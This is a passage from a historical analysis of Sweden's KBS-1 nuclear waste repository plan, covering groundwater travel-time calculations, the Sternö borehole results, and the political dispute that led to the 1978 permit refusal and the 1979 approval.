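*surviving fraction = 2^(−journey time ÷ half-life)*

Plutonium-239, the most common form of plutonium in spent fuel, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. If it takes 200,000 years to travel through the rock, only 0.3 per cent of it remains. If the rock slows it ten times less effectively, it takes 20,000 years and 56 per cent remains, nearly 180 times as much. An error in the retardation figure can therefore change the dose much more than an equally large error in how much water people drink.

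Retardation matters less for neptunium-237, because about 94 per cent of it would remain even after the 200,000-year journey. Its dose therefore depends mainly on how quickly the glass dissolves and how much clean water dilutes it. If the glass dissolves twice as fast, the yearly dose roughly doubles.

Whether the canister lasts 1,000 or 2,000 years makes little difference to the peak dose, which arrives after 200,000 years. Very early failures would matter more, because about a tenth of the strontium-90 and caesium-137 remains after a century.

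The amount of water moving through the rock probably matters most, because it affects several steps at once. Engineers estimate it with Darcy's law:

*flow = permeability × slope of the water table*

Permeability measures how easily water passes through the rock. With a permeability of 10⁻⁹ (one billionth) metres per second and a water table that drops 6 metres per kilometre, about 0.2 litres of water flow through each square metre a year, or roughly a glass a year past the side of each canister. In a fracture zone with 100 times the permeability, the flow is 100 times greater for the same slope.

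The speed of the water also depends on how much of the rock consists of open cracks. If cracks make up a thousandth of its volume, a flow of 0.2 litres per square metre means the water advances about 20 centimetres a year and takes 2,500 years to travel 500 metres. If they make up only a ten-thousandth, the same flow passes through a smaller space and covers the distance in 250 years, so the waste has a tenth of the time to decay.

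More water in the rock would corrode the canister faster, help the glass dissolve and carry radioactive material to the surface sooner, so the barriers were less independent than they appear when listed. KBS gave the very low flow of water as a main reason for expecting a dose a hundred times smaller than its calculated maximum. The safety case depended heavily on having the right rock, and KBS had less than a year to investigate it.

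### Field work at Sternö, Finnsjön and Kråkemåla

KBS hired the Geological Survey of Sweden, a government agency, in February 1977. The same month, KBS and PRAV invited many geologists to a conference on the bedrock. Many of the participants' suggestions led to new studies, and the geologists discussed the results at a second conference in October.

The geology volume of KBS's *Handling of Spent Nuclear Fuel and Final Storage of Vitrified High Level Reprocessing Waste* (1977) describes how the Survey chose the study areas. The Survey looked along the east coast between Uppland and Blekinge, near the power stations and away from areas with more earthquakes. It wanted flat land, where the water table has little slope, and plenty of bare rock, where geologists can see the cracks. It also preferred common granite and gneiss, which future miners would have little reason to dig up. Because of the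 deadline, it ruled out some promising areas where ownership was complicated or the owner would not allow drilling.

The Survey drilled just over 5,000 metres of core in five areas and chose three for closer study. To measure permeability, the drillers sealed off a short section of a borehole, usually two metres, pumped in water under pressure and recorded how much the rock took up. They also examined the cores for breaks and lowered television cameras into the holes.

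Sternö, near Karlshamn in Blekinge, gave the best results. Engineers had already dug large caverns into the gneiss there, and the small amount of water leaking into them suggested a permeability of about 10⁻⁹ metres per second only 50 metres below the surface. Drilling to 500 metres found mostly watertight rock and no crushed zones. From these data, KBS calculated that at most 0.2 litres of water would flow through each square metre of rock a year at that depth. KBS considered the coastal gneiss of Blekinge the most attractive rock it had studied.

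The results from the other two areas were more mixed. At Finnsjön, three boreholes in granite-like rock at least 1,800 million years old indicated a water flow of about 0.1 litres per square metre a year. That was lower than the figure for Sternö, but it applied to large blocks of sound rock, and some of the fracture zones between them carried more water. Kråkemåla, north of the Oskarshamn power station, has very uniform granite. KBS calculated a flow of about 0.15 litres in the less permeable parts and considerably more in a crushed zone. To make a repository safe at either site, the builders would have to know where these zones were and fit the tunnels between them.

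The geology volume was frank about how little time there had been: "Time has not yet permitted a more fundamental analysis of the data."

### The Stripa mine

KBS also ran experiments in an abandoned mine at Stripa, north of Lindesberg, where tunnels gave access to granite about 350 metres underground. It used the mine to study how blasting and heat affect rock and how groundwater moves at depth. A large heating experiment was meant to imitate the effect of hot canisters. The Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California took part, with money from the US government.

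KBS expected to wait a couple of years for the results of the heating experiment, and its own tests would also finish too late for the report. It wrote that the results would not affect the basic conclusions and would mainly help engineers refine the design. KBS had some basis for this, because the waste would have cooled for decades before burial and each canister would give off little heat. But one purpose of the experiments was to find out how heat and blasting change the cracks in granite, so KBS was ruling out a serious surprise before it had the measurements.

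### No proposed site

KBS did not propose any of the study areas as the site for the repository. It argued that the three areas contained the country's most common rock types, so similar conditions should exist in many other places.

The argument is stronger on the type of rock than on its cracks. Granite is easy to find in Sweden, but groundwater flow at Kråkemåla varied considerably within a single, very uniform body of it, so finding out whether a particular square kilometre is sound enough requires drilling there. Reviewers soon pointed out this weakness, and in October 1978 the Government refused the first two permits because nobody had shown that a large enough body of suitable rock existed.

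## The first review of KBS-1 and the refusal of October 1978

Vattenfall applied for permission to fuel Ringhals 3 on 6 December 1977, the day before KBS published its report, KBS-1. Johansson and Steen record that the application included the report and contracts with the French state company COGEMA, which would reprocess the fuel at its UP3-A plant at La Hague. In 1978 the company building Forsmark applied to fuel Forsmark 1, relying on the same report.

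The companies announced that they had found an absolutely safe method. Olof Johansson, the energy minister, replied that the Act left that judgement to the Government, and that he would have been surprised if the industry had found its own proposal inadequate. According to Anshelm, Johansson strongly doubted that the waste problem could be solved at all, but chose to wait for the reviewers' comments.

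### Written comments in place of hearings

Swedish governments usually send an important proposal to public bodies, universities and other organisations, which reply in writing. *How Sweden plans to dispose of nuclear waste*, an article in the American *Sierra Club Bulletin*, describes this system as Sweden's alternative to hearings, with mediators to resolve points of dissent. By the Government's count, 24 Swedish and 23 foreign bodies examined KBS-1. Asking so many foreign bodies made sense because KBS had already hired about 450 outside specialists, and a country as small as Sweden had few others.

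Rydberg writes that the Swedish reviewers had no previous involvement in the project. The physicist Sten Lindeberg disagreed, arguing in *Svenska Dagbladet* in September 1978 that nearly all the important bodies that approved KBS-1 had ties to KBS, while the critical ones were independent. Such ties are a reason to read favourable comments carefully, but they do not make the comments wrong. The pattern could have an innocent explanation, since KBS had tried to hire the people who knew most about the subject.

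Olof Johansson had insisted on keeping the state authorities out of the KBS project and leaving the proof to the companies, which helped the authorities stay independent as reviewers. But the applicants ran the project that produced the evidence, and Anshelm concludes that the industry became in some respects its own examiner.

Rydberg and the American professor John Winchester also wrote a review for the Government that tried to sort out the scientific disagreements. They proposed that "absolutely safe" should mean that neither extreme events nor slow leakage could ever cause doses above the limits that the ICRP recommended at the time. KBS's highest calculated dose was 13 millirem a year, far below the limit of 500.

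The two men still disagreed about whether the plan met their definition. In June 1978 Winchester wrote in *Svenska Dagbladet* that the scientific evidence was not sufficient. Less than three weeks later Rydberg wrote in the same newspaper that the repository could do no more harm than ordinary drinking water. Their definition set a limit on the dose, but people could still dispute whether KBS had calculated the dose correctly. *Nuclear politics in Sweden*, an article in the magazine *Environment* that describes their review in detail, lists reliance on uncertain data among the plan's shortcomings.

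The Energy Commission, a government inquiry into future energy supply, also examined the proposal. Rydberg assured it that geologists were united behind KBS-1, but several soon contradicted him in public.

### SKI's opinion of 9 May 1978

The safety regulator, SKI, came out in favour. *SKIs och regeringens ställningstaganden till SKBs forsknings- och utvecklingsprogram* (Löfgren and Andersson 1998), a study written for SKI, summarises its opinion. SKI found that KBS-1 relied mainly on known technology and that engineers could build it after further studies. It expected very small releases of radioactivity during the first thousand years. For later periods, it considered KBS's assumptions very cautious and thought more realistic ones would give much lower releases.

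SKI concluded that KBS-1 met the Act's requirements on the matters within its remit. According to Löfgren and Andersson's summary, SKI described the safety of the barriers as *betryggande*, or satisfactory. The Act used that word for the reprocessing contract, but required storage to be "completely safe". SKI evidently saw little practical difference between the two standards, and Parliament's industry committee had allowed for that interpretation.

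The opinion deserves most weight on the engineered parts of the design, which were closest to SKI's normal work, and less on the rock. When SKI had to judge new boreholes the following winter, it appointed outside geologists because it considered its own expertise in geology insufficient.

### Objections to the rock and the groundwater calculations

The bedrock attracted more criticism than any other part of KBS-1. In the summer of 1978, the geologist Nils-Axel Mörner argued that it was neither stable nor predictable, and compared it to "a living body". He thought measurements of the rock's present state could not support forecasts of how it would behave. He called for many years of field tests, but left open whether even these would be enough.

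Rydberg replied that geologists could predict continued stability in south-eastern Sweden for millions of years. The long history of the Swedish bedrock supports him on large movements. It is weaker evidence about the small movements that also matter to a repository, such as a new crack that lets water reach the canisters. Mörner went too far in dismissing all present measurements, because a borehole can at least show that a place is already unsuitable.

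Some geologists at the Geological Survey of Sweden also objected, although the Survey had chosen and drilled the study areas for KBS. In the weeks after the October decision, they complained that others had forced conclusions from their data that they would not draw themselves. They described geology as a science that mainly studies the past and is poorly suited to forecasting. Bertil Ringberg, who worked for the Survey in Lund, wanted Sweden to produce as little waste as possible until better evidence existed. Anshelm stresses that these geologists were defending their science and were not necessarily against nuclear power, so their complaint is harder to dismiss as political.

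Winchester and another foreign professor, Dean Abrahamson, thought it was still unclear how groundwater would leach the waste. They also saw gaps in the work on canisters and on where to put the repository. SKI replied, in effect, that KBS had allowed for such gaps by choosing cautious figures.

Other critics focused on the lack of a chosen site. *Skånska Dagbladet*, a newspaper close to the Centre Party, argued that nobody could judge how safe a method was without knowing the conditions where it would be used. KBS answered that its study areas were typical of Swedish rock. *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem*, an account by the Swedish anti-nuclear movement Folkkampanjen, reports that reviewers were especially critical because no known bedrock met the conditions that KBS-1 assumed.

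Some foreign reviewers had asked for much longer studies of a repository that had to work for hundreds of thousands of years. Göran Ekberg, the head of the private power company Sydkraft, agreed that they had a case, but he blamed the Government for rushing the work. He added that other reviewers had called the design "over-safe".

### Objections to the canister, the glass and the missing plutonium

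Lindeberg made the most serious accusations. He had compared KBS's main report with its technical reports and claimed that at least 13 of the first 66 technical reports described major problems that the main report left out. According to Lindeberg, the properties of the glass did not match, one technical report found the proposed way of making the canister unworkable, and several raised doubts about the durability of titanium. He also accused KBS of manipulating the borehole results and called the whole report a forgery.

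These claims differ in strength. A large project should produce some reports that describe problems, and Lindeberg could make his comparison only because he had access to them. If the main report left out important doubts about titanium, that was a fault, because ministers were much more likely to read it than the 66 technical reports. A charge of forgery also needs evidence of intent. When the Government refused the permits, it cited missing geological evidence and did not accuse KBS of falsifying any.

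The journalist Sven Anér objected that KBS-1 did not cover the other long-lived waste from reprocessing, and called disposing of that waste the hardest problem of all. Folkkampanjen makes a similar complaint about the separated plutonium, which neither the companies nor the authorities counted as waste. KBS had a good legal answer to both objections in the wording of section 2, but that answer was less useful to anyone who wanted to know whether Sweden could deal with everything reprocessing left behind.

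Anér also found it suspicious that Sweden claimed to have solved in months a problem that American experts still considered unsolved. This objection did not identify any error in KBS-1. Rydberg later named the US National Academy of Sciences among the reviewers who gave the KBS project strong support.

### Johansson and Steen's recalculation

Olof Johansson asked two energy researchers, Thomas B. Johansson and Peter Steen, to compile the comments. Their 197-page Swedish report, *Radioactive waste from nuclear power*, came out in August 1978. They reviewed the comments and recalculated the doses from leaking waste, replacing some of KBS's assumptions with their own.

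Ministers can learn more from a recalculation than from another expert opinion, because it shows how much the result depends on the inputs. The following arithmetic, which is not taken from Johansson and Steen, shows why this mattered for KBS-1. If one input were ten times worse than KBS assumed, and the dose rose in proportion, the peak would go from 13 to 130 millirem a year, still below the ICRP limit. Two such errors together would give 1,300 millirem, which is over the limit. Three inputs that were each three and a half times worse would also exceed it, at about 560 millirem.

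KBS could reply that its inputs were already cautious. If the true dose was likely to be a hundredth of the calculated one, as KBS believed, the combined error would have to be about 3,800-fold for the dose to reach the limit. The argument therefore depended on whether the inputs were as cautious as KBS claimed, which was hardest to establish for the rock.

In September, Vattenfall and KBS complained that the report left out favourable comments and exaggerated minor remarks by critics of nuclear power. Anshelm also describes it as a summary of the most critical comments, so it probably gave a one-sided picture of the balance of opinion. The complaint does not affect the recalculated doses, whose validity depends on whether the new assumptions were reasonable.

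Johansson and Steen did not think calculations alone could decide the case. In an article published just after the ministers agreed on their decision, they called the Act a question of values. Some experts thought an owner had "shown" safe storage with credible calculations. Others wanted experimental evidence, or practical tests lasting several years. With such different standards of proof, experts could agree on every measurement and still reach different answers.

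The same problem affected the words "absolutely safe". Kåre Hannerz, an engineer at Asea-Atom, argued that in the worst case a few people living several hundred thousand years from now would receive a dose no higher than today's natural radiation. He pointed out that nobody required anything similar of the waste from coal or oil. Gustaf Jonnergård of the Centre Party replied to arguments of this kind that nobody could guarantee safety for thousands of years in a society whose organisation was unknown. Hannerz was right that the standard was exceptional, but Parliament had made it so deliberately. The comparison with coal could therefore show that the Act was unwise, but not that KBS-1 satisfied it.

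In April 1978 Prime Minister Fälldin said that the Government would consider the Act satisfied only if all the experts agreed, and that this would take a miracle. Section 2 did not require unanimity. Under Fälldin's test, a single dissenting reviewer among the 47 bodies that commented could have stopped a reactor.

### The compromise of 29 September

By September the ministers had the comments, SKI's opinion and the recalculated doses, but they still disagreed. Rydberg writes that most reviewers were favourable and some critical, and that the coalition partners could not agree on how to interpret this. The newspapers disagreed too. *Arbetet*, a Social Democratic paper, saw almost unanimous approval of KBS-1, while *Dagens Nyheter*, which was critical of nuclear power, saw too many unanswered questions.

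The three parties settled on a compromise on 29 September, and the formal decision followed on 5 October. It refused both applications, on these terms:

- The reprocessing contracts met the requirements of the Act.
- The owners did not have to name a definite site for the repository.
- They had not shown that Sweden had a large enough rock formation, about 500 metres down, with the properties that KBS-1 assumed.
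- They could drill more boreholes and apply again. SKI would assess the results, and the Government undertook to grant the permits if SKI found that the uncertainty was gone.

The contracts passed even though their practical value had become doubtful. Sweden used uranium enriched in the United States, and the American government had a contractual right to stop its transfer to a third country. Anshelm writes that President Carter used this right because reprocessing produced plutonium that could end up in weapons. The Government evidently did not require certainty that the fuel would reach France.

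### From absolute safety to a large enough rock

The Act required proof that the waste could be stored with absolute safety. The October 1978 decision narrowed the question to whether a few more boreholes could show that a certain volume of rock existed.

There were good reasons for the new condition. It made clear to the owners what was missing. Drillers could test at least part of it, whereas no one could test a general claim about absolute safety. It also addressed the largest gap in the application, because KBS had not mapped a body of rock big enough to hold a repository.

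But the required properties came from KBS's own safety analysis. Finding a suitable rock formation would confirm one input to the dose calculation and leave the others untested. If the titanium corroded too quickly, or the rock held back the waste less well than KBS thought, the repository could be unsafe even if the owners met the new condition. And if Mörner was right that nobody could predict how the rock would behave, more boreholes would not help.

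Accounts differ on what the Government decided on these other points. Löfgren and Andersson write that it took no position on the KBS-1 method. KBS wrote in its 1979 summary, which SKB publishes, that the Government had otherwise accepted KBS's methods and conclusions. Löfgren and Andersson's account is closer to the wording of the decision, but KBS's is closer to its effect, because the Government had promised permits in return for a favourable finding on the rock. After that, no other objection could stop the reactors unless ministers broke their promise.

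The choice of SKI also mattered. SKI had already concluded in May, before anyone drilled the extra holes, that KBS-1 met the Act. According to Folkkampanjen, SKI's board had one member from the Centre Party and five from parties that supported nuclear power. The Centre Party had been able to block a permit inside the coalition, but it now agreed to follow the finding of a body where it had almost no influence.

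### The charge of secret dealings

The coalition parties described the decision very differently. Gösta Bohman, the Moderate leader, said that 99 per cent of the Act's requirements were met. Ola Ullsten, the Liberal leader, thought the solution was close. Fälldin and Olof Johansson insisted that the remaining question was a key one and that some geologists doubted whether rock storage was suitable at all. Their estimates of how long the extra work would take differed just as widely.

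| Who | Time needed for the new investigations |
|---|---|
| Lars B. Nilsson, project manager at KBS | A couple of months |
| Jonas Norrby, head of Vattenfall | Three to four months |
| Experts for the Liberals and Moderates | Finished by spring 1979 |
| Centre Party | Several years |

Olof Palme, the leader of the opposition, called the decision a "camouflaged yes". The environmental groups agreed with him and accused Fälldin of betrayal.

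Folkkampanjen goes further and claims the Centre Party was the victim of a plot. In its account, Anders Wijkman of the Moderates and Carl Tham of the Liberals secretly planned the decision with Ingvar Wivstad, who managed KBS, so that it would look like a refusal but work as an approval. At the press conference Fälldin sweated through complicated explanations while Bohman smiled. That evening Centre Party members from all over the country attacked their leaders, who only then understood that their partners had tricked them.

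Folkkampanjen was a party to the conflict and gives no source for its claim of secret planning. Anshelm's history cannot confirm or refute the claim, because he studied only the public debate. He refers readers to books by the political scientist Evert Vedung and the historian Sven-Erik Larsson for the parties' tactics. His evidence fits part of the story. People at KBS and Vattenfall welcomed the decision at once and already had short timetables for the drilling, which would be natural if they had known the terms in advance, but equally natural if they simply thought they had won. Wijkman's sympathies were also public, since he had argued in a newspaper in June that the industry had shown it could solve the waste problem.

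The claim that the Centre Party was deceived is harder to accept. The Government had stated publicly that the permits would follow if SKI was satisfied, and the Centre Party's ministers had agreed to that statement. Their partners may have misled them about how quickly the drilling would be finished, but hardly about what a favourable result would mean. Folkkampanjen itself writes elsewhere in the same account that the party gave up its influence over the rock question to keep peace in the Government. Private contacts between KBS and the two other parties are quite possible, but the terms of the compromise are enough to explain why the Centre Party's supporters were angry.

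### The fall of the Fälldin government

The anger left Fälldin with few options. He and Olof Johansson promised to make no more compromises on nuclear power, but the decision they had just accepted committed them to fuelling two reactors if SKI approved the rock. In October the government could no longer contain the conflict over Ringhals 3, and Fälldin resigned.

Rydberg attributes the collapse to the disagreement over the reviewers' conclusions, and Folkkampanjen attributes it to the revolt in the Centre Party. Both probably contributed. The reviewers' comments gave each side enough support to hold its position, and the revolt meant that giving way again would badly damage the Centre Party.

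Ullsten formed an all-Liberal minority government, with Tham as energy minister. Neither man shared Fälldin's belief that safe disposal was impossible, and they inherited a promise to grant the permits once SKI was satisfied with the rock.

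## The Sternö boreholes and the approval of June 1979

After October 1978, permission to fuel Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 depended on whether Sweden had a large enough body of rock with the properties that KBS-1 assumed. KBS concentrated on Sternö, the peninsula near Karlshamn where it had found its best rock in 1977. Its contractors were due to report in February 1979, about four months after the decision, roughly as the head of Vattenfall had predicted.

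*Sternö study site* (Ahlbom, Andersson and colleagues, 1992), a reassessment written for SKB, gives two main reasons for the original choice of the peninsula. A power company owned the land, and engineers had good experience of building rock caverns in the coastal gneiss. Brief visits were the only preliminary study. This was a defensible way to start, because KBS needed only an example of suitable rock, not the best site in Sweden. But in October 1978 the case for Sternö at repository depth still rested on a single borehole.

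### Four new holes and one deeper one

That borehole, Ka 1, had reached 500 metres in 1977. The drillers now extended it to nearly 800 metres to test whether the good rock continued below the level of the planned tunnels. They also drilled four new holes to vertical depths of 500 to 575 metres.

A slanting hole is more likely to cross a vertical fracture zone than a vertical hole, which can run alongside the zone and miss it. Ka 3 slanted the most and ended roughly 500 metres to the side of its starting point. It crossed Zone 4, a steep fracture zone that divides the site into two blocks. Ka 4 entered Zone 2, another steep zone. Ka 2 and Ka 5 sampled rock outside the zones that KBS's geologists had mapped.

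The table gives the dimensions of the holes and the number of cracks in the cores, from the data in Ahlbom and colleagues' reassessment.

| Hole | Length (m) | Vertical depth (m) | What it examined | Cracks per metre, whole hole | Cracks per metre, 400–500 m along the hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ka 1 (deepened) | 803 | 785 | Rock at and below repository depth | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Ka 2 | 579 | 540 | Rock outside the mapped zones | 0.82 | 0.78 |
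| Ka 3 | 777 | 575 | Zone 4 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Ka 4 | 577 | 540 | Zone 2 | 2.87 | 6.50 |
| Ka 5 | 603 | 500 | Rock outside the mapped zones | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The rock had few cracks at depth in four of the five holes. Ka 1, for example, had about one every 10 metres between 400 and 500 metres. Ka 4, the exception, had one every 15 centimetres over the same stretch, and parts of its core between 200 and 500 metres were crushed rock.

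Instruments lowered into Ka 4 and Ka 5 gave similar results. The logging report, published by SKB (1979), rates the rock as very high quality except for the granite in Ka 4, where the loggers found several badly broken zones with open cracks and a lot of water. The smooth walls of the holes suggested that most cracks were wholly or partly closed.

The cores also showed that the rock at Sternö was more varied than its reputation for coastal gneiss suggested. Only 36 per cent of the core was gneiss, while another 36 per cent was foliated granodiorite, a granite-like rock, and most of the rest was granite and mixed rock. This variety probably did little to weaken KBS's argument, because the geologists saw no significant difference in cracking between the rock types.

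### Water tests under time pressure

The water tests mattered more than the number of cracks, because one open crack can carry more water than many closed ones. In the core from Ka 3, for example, Zone 4 appeared as only 2 metres of more heavily broken rock, but the water tests suggested a zone about 50 metres wide.

KBS's contractors tested four of the holes from 250 metres down to the bottom. They ran out of time before testing Ka 4, the hole with the worst rock. According to Ahlbom and colleagues, the contractors tested it in the autumn of 1979, after the Government had approved KBS-1. SKI and the ministers therefore had the cores and logs from Ka 4 but no measurements of its permeability.

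In its evaluation for KBS, published by SKB (1979), the Geological Survey acknowledged that the February deadline had put the work under great time pressure and that some of the permeability measurements were unfinished. The Survey also left out its geophysical logs from Ka 4 and Ka 5 because electric currents leaking from the nearby power station made them hard to interpret.

Even with more time, each test would have measured only a small volume of rock around the hole, whereas the repository would cover about a square kilometre. Hagconsult, an engineering firm working for KBS, discussed this problem in another report published by SKB (1979) and thought it was difficult to obtain representative values for a depth of 500 metres. The firm ran a larger experiment at an existing facility, comparing the pressure in a curtain of injected water with the amount of water lost. The pressure readings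 confirmed its assumptions about the overall flow there.

### Seven geologists against one

Seven of the eight outside geologists SKI had appointed to assess the drilling concluded that the Sternö area was unusable. The eighth, Hjelmqvist, dissented. Disagreement over nuclear power is unlikely to explain the split, since SKI chose the group and had itself supported KBS-1 the previous May.

The main dispute was about how many fracture zones crossed the site. KBS's geologists had identified six possible zones from aerial photographs, topographical maps and surface mapping. SKI's consultants saw several more and thought some of these were nearly horizontal.

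A zone's direction greatly affects how easily builders can avoid it. A vertical zone removes a strip from the usable area, but builders can put tunnels on either side of it. A flat zone can extend under the whole repository and carry water sideways from every part of it, so moving the tunnels a little does not help.

KBS accepted that one of the additional zones, the Kölö zone, might exist. KBS and its contractors, including the Geological Survey, rejected the others mainly because the cores showed no sign of them. This was good evidence against the flat zones, since a flat zone that extended across the site should have crossed most of the holes, whichever way they slanted. It was weaker evidence against the steep zones, which can pass between two holes without touching either.

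Later evidence also counts against the flat zones. Ahlbom and colleagues saw no reason in the core logs to suspect extensive flat zones. They also noted that Sternö is a small peninsula surrounded by sea, and experience at Finnsjön suggested that a flat zone would probably have preserved salty water beneath it. The Sternö holes contained no such water, even at 800 metres. The chemical samples offer less support, since they came from no deeper than about 400 metres, were somewhat salty and were not very reliable. The crews had used prototype instruments and done nothing to prevent contamination from the drilling.

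Thirteen years after the decision, the central geological disagreement, over the steep zones, was still unresolved. KBS eventually recognised seven zones, including Kölö, but only two had been examined with boreholes. Ahlbom and colleagues thought further large zones unlikely because four of the holes had so few cracks, but they expected new drilling to change the assumed shape of the known zones and perhaps rule some out. They did not evaluate the consultants' map and recommended that SKB do so if it ever reconsidered the site.

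### Groundwater travel time

The consultants also demanded tighter rock than KBS considered necessary. Much depends here on how long groundwater takes to travel from the repository to the surface:

*t = L × n / (K × i)*

In this equation, *t* is the travel time, *L* is the length of the path, and *n* is the porosity, the share of the rock's volume that consists of open, connected cracks. As in Darcy's law, *K* is the permeability and *i* is the gradient, or slope of the water table.

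With KBS's permeability for good rock, the gradient of 0.0063 that its flow figure for Sternö implies, and an illustrative porosity of 0.001, the calculation for a path of 500 metres is:

*t = 500 × 0.001 / (10⁻⁹ × 0.0063) ≈ 79 billion seconds, or about 2,500 years*

The next table shows how other inputs change the answer. The steeper gradient, 0.05, is the upper end of the range implied by a later groundwater model of Sternö. The permeabilities of 10⁻¹¹, for sound rock below 300 metres, and 10⁻⁶, for fracture zones, come from the same model.

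| Case, for a path of 500 m | Permeability (m/s) | Gradient | Porosity | Travel time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBS's permeability and flow | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0063 | 0.001 | 2,500 |
| Fewer open cracks | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0063 | 0.0001 | 250 |
| Steeper water table | 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 | 0.001 | 320 |
| Fewer open cracks and a steeper water table | 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 32 |
| The same, in much tighter rock | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 3,200 |
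| A path entirely within a fracture zone | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0063 | 0.001 | 2.5 |

Solving the equation for permeability explains how two geologists can accept the same measurements but set different requirements for the rock:

*K = L × n / (t × i)*

Suppose both want the water to take at least 2,500 years. With KBS's gradient and a porosity of 0.001, a permeability of 10⁻⁹ is low enough. If the porosity is a tenth of that, the permeability has to be ten times lower, and if the gradient is also 0.05, about 80 times lower. Someone who uses more cautious inputs can therefore require less permeable rock even when nobody disputes the borehole results.

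The later model was favourable to KBS on the flow through sound rock. Ahlbom and colleagues used it to derive flow rates of 2 to 16 millilitres per square metre a year at a depth of 500 metres, less than a tenth of KBS's upper figure of 0.2 litres. They considered these rates very uncertain. The modellers had no detailed three-dimensional map of the cracks and had not used the available measurements of the water table. They also did not know whether the water at repository depth circulated only under the peninsula or belonged to a larger regional system.

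Ahlbom and colleagues ranked porosity among the least important things to find out at Sternö. A tenfold error in porosity causes a tenfold error in travel time, but the permeability in their model differed by a factor of 100,000 between sound rock and a fracture zone. Porosity also matters little for a substance that sticks strongly to the rock, because the sticking causes nearly all of its delay. They thought the most useful information would be where the deep water came from and which cracks connected with each other.

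The last row of the table shows why the connections mattered so much. Water that enters a fracture zone can reach the surface within a few years, so most of the delay has to come from the sound rock between the canister and the zone. Fifty metres of sound rock delays the water by about 250 years at KBS's permeability, and by about 25,000 years at a permeability of 10⁻¹¹. A safety case for Sternö therefore needed a reliable map of the zones as well as good values for the rock between them.

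### From thirteen reactors to two

More fracture zones also meant less room for waste. KBS-1 needed about 1 square kilometre for 9,000 canisters from 13 reactors, or about 110 square metres per canister. On the consultants' assumptions, Sternö had only about 0.3 square kilometres of usable rock, enough for about 2,500 canisters.

The area can shrink quickly. For example, a vertical zone 30 metres wide, with a safety margin of 50 metres on each side, takes up a strip 130 metres wide. If the strip crosses a square kilometre from one side to the other, it removes 0.13 square kilometres. Five such strips that did not overlap would remove 0.65 square kilometres and leave 0.35.

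The remaining area was much too small for the whole programme, but large enough for the two reactors whose owners had applied. Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 would need about 1,400 canisters over 30 years. That figure is two thirteenths of 9,000, which assumes every reactor needs the same number. The two were somewhat larger than average, so dividing the canisters by electrical output gives nearly 1,600, which would still fit.

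| Waste to be stored | Canisters | Area needed (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 reactors | 9,000 | 1.0 |
| The six running reactors plus Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 | about 5,500 | about 0.6 |
| Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 only | about 1,400 | about 0.16 |
| *Room left at Sternö on the consultants' assumptions* | *about 2,500* | *about 0.3* |

KBS-1 described a repository for the waste from all of Sweden's reactors, but by the spring of 1979 the question had narrowed again, and it was enough to find room for the waste from two.

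This had some basis in the law. Section 2 of the Act applied to one reactor at a time and did not require its owner to deal with other owners' waste. The section did not cover the six reactors already running. KBS had also offered Sternö only as an example, so the whole programme's waste did not have to fit under that one peninsula.

But the narrow calculation left out much of the waste that a real repository would have to take. Once Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 were running, Sweden would have eight reactors, and the remaining rock would hold less than half of their lifetime waste. Counting one application at a time also lets each new applicant point to the same rock, which will then always look large enough. The Government later used KBS-1 to license two more reactors, and the four together would need about 2,800 canisters, while the rock had room for 2,500.

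### SKI's opinion of 27 March 1979

SKI's board gave its opinion on 27 March 1979. A majority found that the owners had met the remaining condition, even though seven of the eight consultants had rejected the area.

The board believed its remit was limited to the additional geological work the Government had asked about, so it saw no need to reconsider the whole of KBS-1. This was a fair reading of the October decision, in which ministers had named the rock as the only missing part. But it meant that nobody reopened the other objections, such as those about titanium and retardation, before the reactors got their permits.

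The majority also judged the rock together with the other barriers. Folkkampanjen quotes the board as writing that the importance of the rock "must not be exaggerated" if the other barriers worked satisfactorily. This is sound in principle, because a repository with several barriers should not fail just because one is worse than expected. KBS's calculated dose could also have risen tenfold without exceeding the ICRP limit.

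This argument is harder to reconcile with the restricted remit. If the board's task was only to decide whether the rock had the properties that KBS-1 assumed, a good canister could not make up for bad rock. If the canister and the glass did count, the board needed to ask how well they would work in worse rock than KBS had planned for, because both depended on the rock letting little water through.

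The majority added that the Act did not require strict proof. Parliament's industry committee had said much the same when it ruled out a "purely draconian application", and no investigation could have proved how rock would behave over 200,000 years. It was harder to decide how much evidence was enough. The board had five boreholes, one of them without water tests, and a clear majority of its own specialists had advised against the site.

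### Olsson and Johansson dissent

One dissenting member, Olsson, objected that the bill had placed the burden of proof on the owners, not the consultants. The owners had to show that the consultants' extra fracture zones did not exist, or that the repository would be safe even if they did.

Olsson's position fits the wording of the Act better than the majority's, because an applicant has hardly "shown" that a site is suitable when seven of eight independent specialists think it is not. Without a limit, though, this principle would let any reviewer block a permit by suggesting another possible fault in the rock. A workable rule would have needed a threshold for how strong an objection must be before the owner has to answer it. Section 2 contained no such threshold, but the consultants' objections were specific enough for further drilling to test at least some of them.

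Another member, Johansson (not the former energy minister), had the same doubts but favoured starting the reactors. He proposed capping the total amount of waste, which would give geologists about five years for more studies.

At KBS's rates, the two new reactors would produce about 230 canisters of waste in five years, about a sixth of their lifetime total, so a mistake about the rock would involve much less waste when it was discovered. The owners would start earning money and have a strong reason to finish the studies properly, because the reactors could not keep running indefinitely without a better answer.

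Johansson's proposal would allow new waste that had no proven place to go, which the Act was meant to prevent. Stopping a reactor after five years would also be expensive and unpopular, so the Government might raise the cap instead. Even so, the proposal matched the evidence better than an unlimited permit did, because the boreholes had given good reason to keep investigating Sternö but had not settled whether anyone could build a repository there.

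### The "political boreholes"

Critics later called the Sternö holes "political boreholes", but they meant different things by it. Folkkampanjen applies the term to the Government's decision to hand responsibility for the rock to SKI. *Model or Muddle?*, a critical chapter on Swedish nuclear waste policy, uses it for the more serious charge that KBS-1 depended on rock without cracks, and that the authorities found such rock at Sternö only in a part where nobody had drilled. Folkkampanjen also makes the claim about the undrilled part.

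KBS's dose calculation assumed that water would move through cracks, so the claim about crack-free rock is wrong. Every hole contained cracks, but in four of the five they were sparse at depth, and the deepest part of Ka 1 had almost none. The cores therefore do not support Folkkampanjen's view that the rock was bad wherever anyone drilled.

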